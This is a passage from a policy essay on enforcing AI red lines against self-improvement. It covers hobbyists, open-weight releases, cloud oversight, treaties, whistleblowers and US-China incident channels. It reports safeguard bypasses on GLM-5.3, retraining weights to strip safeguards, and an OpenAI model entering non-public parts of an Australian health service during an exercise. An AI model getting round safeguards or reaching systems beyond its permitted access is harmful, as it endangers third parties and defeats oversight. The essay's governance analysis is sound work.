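But the limit is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. If that continued, agents that cost $10,000 to run today would cost between $100 and $400 in two years. Those figures are for using a model, and the price of training one may not fall at the same rate. But if the computation needed for training also fell fivefold a year, then after four years the 1,100 years would shrink to less than two. Hobbyists could then train the equivalent of a current frontier model, although the frontier would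 presumably have advanced.

Hobbyists can also pool their discoveries. By 10 June, people had made 12,439 copies of the autoresearch code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, according to legost.in's *autoresearch*. Most of those copies probably never ran an experiment. But if 1,000 people each published a different change that made training 0.1% faster, and all the changes worked together, training would be 2.7 times as fast. In practice, many people would find the same changes, and some changes would help only small models.

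Whoever had the most chips would benefit most from hobbyists' discoveries. Karpathy expects all the frontier companies to have swarms of agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas at larger scales. A company could test hobbyists' ideas at larger scales too. A red line that restricted how companies used such discoveries would therefore address much of the danger without requiring surveillance of private homes.

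This argument is weaker if a red line holds the companies back. If frontier companies stopped improving their models for six months while open-weight developers carried on at their previous pace, a three-month lead would disappear halfway through the pause. Hobbyists with rented chips could then use agents as capable as the companies' own. A long pause would therefore need to cover the release of powerful open-weight models too.

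A ban on small experiments seems hard to justify today because it would cover thousands of students tuning toy models and prevent very little. A narrower rule could forbid unattended loops that change the weights of the most capable open models. Those loops need much more hardware, so hobbyists would usually have to rent it from a company that could notice what they were doing.

### What happened when record companies sued file-sharers

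The best-known attempt to deter ordinary people from breaking the law on their home computers is probably the American record industry's campaign against music file-sharing. The industry sued 261 people on a single day in September 2003 and about 35,000 by the end of 2008. Most settled for a few thousand dollars.

The lawsuits seemed to work at first. In surveys by the Pew Research Center's internet project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, though some people may have stopped admitting to it. By early 2004 the share was back up to 18%.

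Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided that problem by tracking what more than 2,000 people actually shared. They reported in 2006 that heavy sharers cut back substantially after the legal threats, but that plenty of music remained available. One person can supply a song or a model's weights to thousands of others, so deterring most sharers does not make either scarce.

With about 7,000 lawsuits a year among roughly 20 million downloaders, each person had a 0.035% chance of being sued in a given year. A typical settlement was $4,000, so the expected penalty was $1.40 a year. News coverage probably made the risk seem much larger, which would explain why so many people stopped and why the effect didn't last.

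Something similar happened in Sweden, where a law that took effect in 2009 made it easier to identify file-sharers. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang found that internet traffic fell by 16% over the next six months. The effect then faded, possibly because so few cases reached court.

Larger penalties didn't solve the problem. A court ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, and she said she couldn't pay. Joel Tenenbaum, a student who owed $675,000 for 30 songs, went bankrupt.

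Enforcing an AI red line against hobbyists would be harder than enforcing copyright against file-sharers. Record companies could find file-sharers by joining the same networks, but outsiders can't see an experiment run on a private computer. Record companies could also benefit from cutting file-sharing by half, whereas halving the number of dangerous experiments might not be enough if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

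### Norms in amateur biology

Amateur biologists have tried to govern themselves. In 2011, groups in Europe and North America drafted codes of ethics that committed them to safety, openness and peaceful purposes. The FBI sent agents to meet amateurs and asked them to report anything suspicious.

It helped that most amateurs worked in shared spaces at least some of the time, where other members could see an experiment and object to it. In a 2013 survey of more than 300 of them by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, only 8% worked exclusively at home.

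These norms didn't stop people who wanted attention. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits, injected himself in public with DNA meant to make his muscles grow. Four months later Aaron Traywick, who ran a small biotechnology company, injected himself on stage with an untested herpes treatment. Zayner later regretted the example he had set and feared that somebody would get hurt. In 2019 California passed a law about gene-editing kits, but it regulated the sellers, who had to warn customers not to use the kits on themselves.

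Nobody appears to have traced a serious outbreak to an amateur biologist. This is only weak evidence that the norms work, because few amateurs could have caused one.

AI hobbyists don't need a shared laboratory, so they have less contact with each other than hobbyists who do. Their incentives also differ, because the online communities where they meet reward faster training. The nanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Its organisers could require entrants to describe their safety precautions, but that would affect only people who wanted to enter.

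### Could the developer who releases the weights be responsible?

An AI red line could put duties on the companies that hobbyists depend on. California did this with the sellers of gene-editing kits, and in December 2008 the record industry said it would stop mass lawsuits and work with internet providers instead.

The developer of an open-weight model has the most control, but only until it publishes the weights. Before then, it can test whether the model can run a self-improvement loop, and delay or cancel the release. Z.ai, a Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

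The delay does not seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards against hacking between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the nonprofit SaferAI had found a similar weakness in the previous version, which refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it received.

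Better safeguards would not solve the problem, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to ignore them. Safeguards against self-improvement would also be hard to design, because a model that refused to tune another model's training code would be useless to most machine learning students.

A duty not to release some models would therefore be more effective, but legitimate users would lose more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the danger from open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but also acknowledges their benefits, according to The Decoder. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change it or shut it down. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help people defend their systems.

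Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava. A limit on the most capable models would probably spare projects like these. Mozilla also reports that policymakers in Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

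Such a duty couldn't recall models that are already public, and developers outside its reach could still release new ones.

### Hosting platforms and cloud providers

Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub could remove models and software that crossed a red line, or check who was downloading them. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content, and hosts can become liable if they know about such content and don't act. If the law banned certain self-improvement tools, anyone could report a copy to the platform hosting it.

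However, code for self-improvement looks much like other training code. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. If an automatic filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to review more than 20,000 lawful models, and their owners might lose access while they waited. Removing a file also doesn't remove existing copies, which people can share privately or through another site. A platform could make dangerous tools harder to find by chance, but it probably couldn't stop someone determined to get them.

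Cloud providers know who pays and how many chips each customer uses. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models with potentially dangerous capabilities. Governments could extend similar checks to domestic customers to help enforce a red line.

The threshold for reporting is hard to choose. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 10²³ operations on H100s would cost about $230,000, so a reporting duty at that level would miss nearly every hobbyist. A duty at 10²¹ operations, which would cost about $2,300, would catch a serious hobbyist, but also many students and start-ups doing ordinary work. To tell them apart, the provider would have to look at customers' code and data, which a hospital or law firm could reasonably refuse to allow.

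Hobbyists can also avoid the cloud by waiting longer. SkyPilot, a company that makes software for managing cloud computing, gave an autoresearch agent 16 chips and got the best result in about eight hours. It estimated that one chip would have taken 72 hours. Someone who owned a suitable chip could therefore get the same result at home in three days. Hobbyists could also divide the work among several providers, so that each would see only part of it. Neither option is practical for retraining a model the size of Ergo, so cloud providers could help enforce a rule limited to the largest open models.

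Many hobbyists also depend on a company that sells access to a closed model, because closed models make better research agents. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 models in 153 autonomous runs. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 82% of the improvement human contestants had made, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, achieved 52%. However, Fable 5 also worked for more than twice as long. Anthropic could refuse to let its model do this kind of research unattended. That would inconvenience researchers with harmless projects, and a determined hobbyist could switch to Kimi K3 and accept slower progress.

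## What happens when the violator is in another country?

If California capped recursive self-improvement, its attorney general could sue a San Francisco company for breaking the cap, but could do little if Moonshot AI, the Beijing-based developer of Kimi K3, did the same research. Officials can't search a building, seize records or arrest anyone in another country without its government's consent.

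### What a national law can reach abroad

A country has some power over foreign companies that want to do business there. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, and most foreign developers need a representative in the EU. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it or make it withdraw the model.

Countries can also act through a company's shares, subsidiaries or staff. In 2008 the German company Siemens paid $800 million to American authorities over bribes in countries such as Argentina and Bangladesh. The United States could prosecute partly because Siemens had listed its shares in New York. In October 2022 the US barred its citizens and residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip machinery, then told its American staff to stop serving customers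 in China. A similar rule could stop Americans from joining an AI self-improvement project abroad, though it wouldn't stop their foreign colleagues.

Losing access to a market is a weak threat against a company that uses its best models only internally. Suppose a foreign developer expects to earn $10 billion in Europe over the next decade and $20 billion from crossing the red line. It would rather lose the European market than stop. It may not have to choose, because it could sell one model in Europe and use another for research at home.

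A single project can also span several countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government could claim that the violation happened somewhere else. The paper's draft treaty would therefore hold each country responsible for the part of the project that takes place on its territory, including funding the work or hosting the chips.

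Whistleblower protection often stops at the border too. Liu Meng-Lin, a compliance officer for Siemens in China, claimed that the company fired him for reporting suspected bribery. In 2014 an American appeals court rejected his case because the US ban on retaliation did not apply abroad. The SEC can still pay foreign informants even when the ban doesn't protect them, and in the same year it awarded more than $30 million to someone living in another country.

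### When the violator is a government

Suppose the engineer who approved 400 changes in twenty minutes worked for a defence ministry, on a secret project the government started after signing a treaty against it. Domestic regulators would be unlikely to fine the ministry, and foreign courts would usually treat it as immune from lawsuits. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The government could also classify the project, which could make it a crime to tell outsiders about it.

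A violator's colleague who objected would have few places to report the violation. An American on a classified project can take a concern to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but both belong to the same government that is running the project. Reporting it to a foreign inspector could lead to a long prison sentence under the Espionage Act.

A government can also shelter a private company by refusing to enforce the rule, or by classifying the company's work once other countries ask about it. The result is much the same for those countries, because they still depend on information the government wants to keep secret.

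### How treaty proposals would use insiders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, describes six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. The hardware layers still need a lot of research, but governments could set up the human ones at short notice.

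Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues used the models' published credits to count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as people who build and maintain data centres.

An earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews. It rates both as highly feasible and estimates that each would take less than a year to develop, compared with several years for many of the technical mechanisms. These estimates are rough and assume that governments strongly want an agreement.

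Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have written the idea into a draft treaty. Article X would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, including contractors, suppliers and public officials. It would also protect relatives who might suffer for the report, and cancel any contract that forbade such a report. A government that mistreated a whistleblower would violate the treaty and could face sanctions.

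The draft fills a gap. International nuclear inspectors can receive tips, but Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty protects an informant from their own government.

### Reporting under surveillance

Encryption doesn't protect a worker whose government has compromised their computer or put a camera above their desk. Baker and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors run a secure office near the company, and that the treaty require the company to send relevant staff there regularly. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the company couldn't identify a whistleblower by watching who stayed longest.

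At the office, an employee could read what the company had declared about their work, on a screen hidden from the inspectors and the company's representative, and then tell the inspectors whether it was true. Employees could report things that no sensor could measure. For example, if the company had declared that people carefully reviewed every change an agent made, the engineer's colleague could report that one review of 400 changes took twenty minutes.

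The company would also need to know that its staff weren't giving away its secrets. The two sides could agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask, and forbid anyone from handing over models, data or code except through a system that keeps them confidential. The company could ask its employees afterwards whether the inspectors had kept to the agreed questions. That would discourage spying, but it would also give the company an excuse to question everyone who had been to the office.

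A whistleblower might have to leave the country, so Article X would require governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Scher and colleagues note that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment, because it protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution and may not cover someone who reported an AI project. Two US laws are precedents for a special scheme. A 1949 law let the CIA bring up to 100 defectors a year into the country with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists.

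### What could go wrong

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether any incentive to report could overcome a government's determined effort to divide up the work and choose loyal staff. They also expect automation to reduce the number of people who know enough to report. Scher and colleagues think other countries would probably notice a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed. They also warn that governments may see rewards for whistleblowers as paying their citizens to betray them.

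The chance that interviews will expose a violation depends heavily on whom the inspectors talk to. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 50 know about a violation, and each of the 50 has a 10% chance of revealing it in an interview. Interviewing 100 staff at random would expose the violation only about 10% of the time, while interviewing all 50 who know would expose it 99.5% of the time if their answers were independent. That figure would be considerably lower if a government had coached them all. If automation had cut the number who know to five, interviewing all five would expose the violation only 41% of the time, even without coaching.

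The proposals also differ on who else should attend the interviews. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held on neutral ground with guarantees of privacy. The later draft treaty would let the researcher's home government oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. That oversight might make governments more willing to sign the treaty, but few people would report their government in front of one of its officials.

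Acting on a report could be even harder than getting one. Under the draft treaty, inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection demanded by one country goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own executive council votes against it, but no country has ever demanded one.

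If inspection failed, the draft would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A false report from an insider could then do enormous damage, so governments would need other evidence before acting on one.

### Two insiders who exposed weapons programmes

The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed something similar for nuclear disarmament and, in a 1993 book, called it societal verification. Every country would pass a law giving its citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international body.

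No government has adopted Rotblat's law, but insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes without such a law. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, secretly took about 60 photographs there and gave them to *The Sunday Times*, which published his account in October 1986. Experts who studied the material estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

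By then Israel had kept the details of its programme secret for nearly three decades, although American intelligence had identified the site in 1960. The revelation changed very little. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and it has never let international inspectors into Dimona.

Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where others drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission.

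Vladimir Pasechnik had more effect and suffered less for it. He directed a laboratory in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a trip to France. By then the Soviet Union had hidden its violation of the Biological Weapons Convention for 14 years, since the treaty took effect in 1975. Western governments had suspected a violation, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they had not known how large the programme was.

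Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information to press the Soviet leadership in private, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it, though the collapse of the Soviet Union probably mattered more than any single defector. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. Pasechnik gave up his career and his country but lived freely in Britain until his death in 2001.

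Pasechnik may have achieved more than Vanunu for two reasons. He revealed that the Soviet Union was breaching a treaty it had signed, whereas Israel had never joined the non-proliferation treaty. Britain and the United States also wanted to use his information, while the United States did not want to press Israel over Vanunu's photographs. An AI insider would similarly need a rule that the government had accepted and another country willing to act.

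Pasechnik was also an exception among Biopreparat's roughly 30,000 employees. One senior defector in 14 years is about 2 per million employees per year, slightly below the lowest rates that Grimes estimated for other secrets. Many of the staff probably didn't know what their work was for, so the rate among those who did was higher. But the Soviet case shows that a determined government can hide a treaty violation for more than a decade even when thousands of people are working on it.

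### When governments have to report on themselves

A treaty can also require governments to report their own accidents. In 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in response to the Chernobyl disaster five months earlier. The Soviet Union had taken nearly three days to announce the reactor explosion. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive dust on their shoes and traced it to a source abroad.

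The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to give notice immediately if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross into another country and matter for safety there. The country itself judges whether an accident qualifies, and the convention sets no penalty for staying silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its facilities were the source, and no country has accepted responsibility. The levels were harmless, so there may have been no duty to report, but the episode shows how easily a government can refuse to acknowledge a release.

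The Soviet Union had to acknowledge the Chernobyl accident once the fallout reached Sweden. But when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals in 1957, the fallout stayed mostly inside the country, and the government didn't acknowledge the accident until 1989.

Infectious diseases have a stronger reporting system. The first known cases of SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. Governments then revised the International Health Regulations, which since 2007 have given countries 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak and 24 hours after that to notify the WHO if it could be an international emergency. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them.

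This last power mattered in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from health officials in Wuhan about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked China about them the next day and received information on 3 January. The delay was weeks, compared with three months for SARS, though China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang had warned colleagues privately on 30 December. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumours, and he died of COVID-19 in February.

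A country that reports honestly can also suffer for it. South Africa promptly told the WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

The model of self-reporting for companies explains some of this record. Governments face no fine under either treaty, so they weigh the harm from reporting against the likely embarrassment of being caught. If the embarrassment would be twice as harmful as reporting, a government has reason to report only when the chance of exposure is at least 50%. After Chernobyl, exposure was certain because radioactive dust spread abroad. A virus also crosses borders, and doctors elsewhere can identify it. A secret AI project spreads neither fallout nor infection, so the chance of exposure would depend mainly on insiders and spies.

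### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on 26 September 2026 that they would create a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. Six days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York, and the two sides kept the dispute over chip exports out of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

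The United States and China did not explain what would count as an incident. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet leaves the term undefined. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

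EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, what either government had to report, or what would happen after an alert. A likely reason for the delay, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, is that the US proposal covered serious threats to national security and China doesn't want the US to decide alone what qualifies.

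Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. That could be very useful if agents escaped from an American company and attacked computers in China, because Chinese officials might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. But the channel would do little to enforce a red line, because a government secretly running a forbidden project would have no reason to announce it, and an authorised project that hurt nobody might not count as an incident.

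A channel between two countries also leaves out the rest of the world. EconoTimes notes that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia would have had no right to an alert through this channel.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement is close to a red line, but it doesn't specify when either side must send an alert. By early December neither government appeared to have announced using the channel.

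### China's own rules on incidents and whistleblowers

An alert from Beijing would depend on Chinese companies telling their government first. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks in China have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. New York will give AI developers 72 hours to report incidents. The Chinese rules would probably cover an AI agent that caused a large data leak, such as one affecting more than a million people. They don't mention self-improvement, so a company whose agents trained a successor without breaking into anything probably wouldn't have to report it.

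China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap. Companies that offer AI services to the public must remove illegal content, correct the model and tell the authorities, and users can file complaints. But the rules exclude research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, which is where self-improvement would take place. The authorities don't routinely publish companies' reports, so outsiders can't tell how often AI developers have filed one.

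Chinese law encourages some whistleblowers. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to set up systems to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. Since December 2021, people who report serious breaches of market rules, such as those on food and drug safety, have been eligible for rewards of up to one million yuan (about $140,000). These schemes were not designed for AI, and there appears to be no public case of an AI researcher using one.

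China's whistleblowing rules cover only reports to Chinese authorities. Giving state secrets to a foreign organisation can bring life imprisonment, and the government has wide discretion over what counts as a state secret. An engineer in Beijing might therefore be rewarded for telling a Chinese regulator about a dangerous project but imprisoned for telling an American inspector. Article X would forbid prosecuting people who reported a violation to the treaty's inspectors, so both China and the United States would have to change their secrecy laws before their engineers could safely speak to inspectors.
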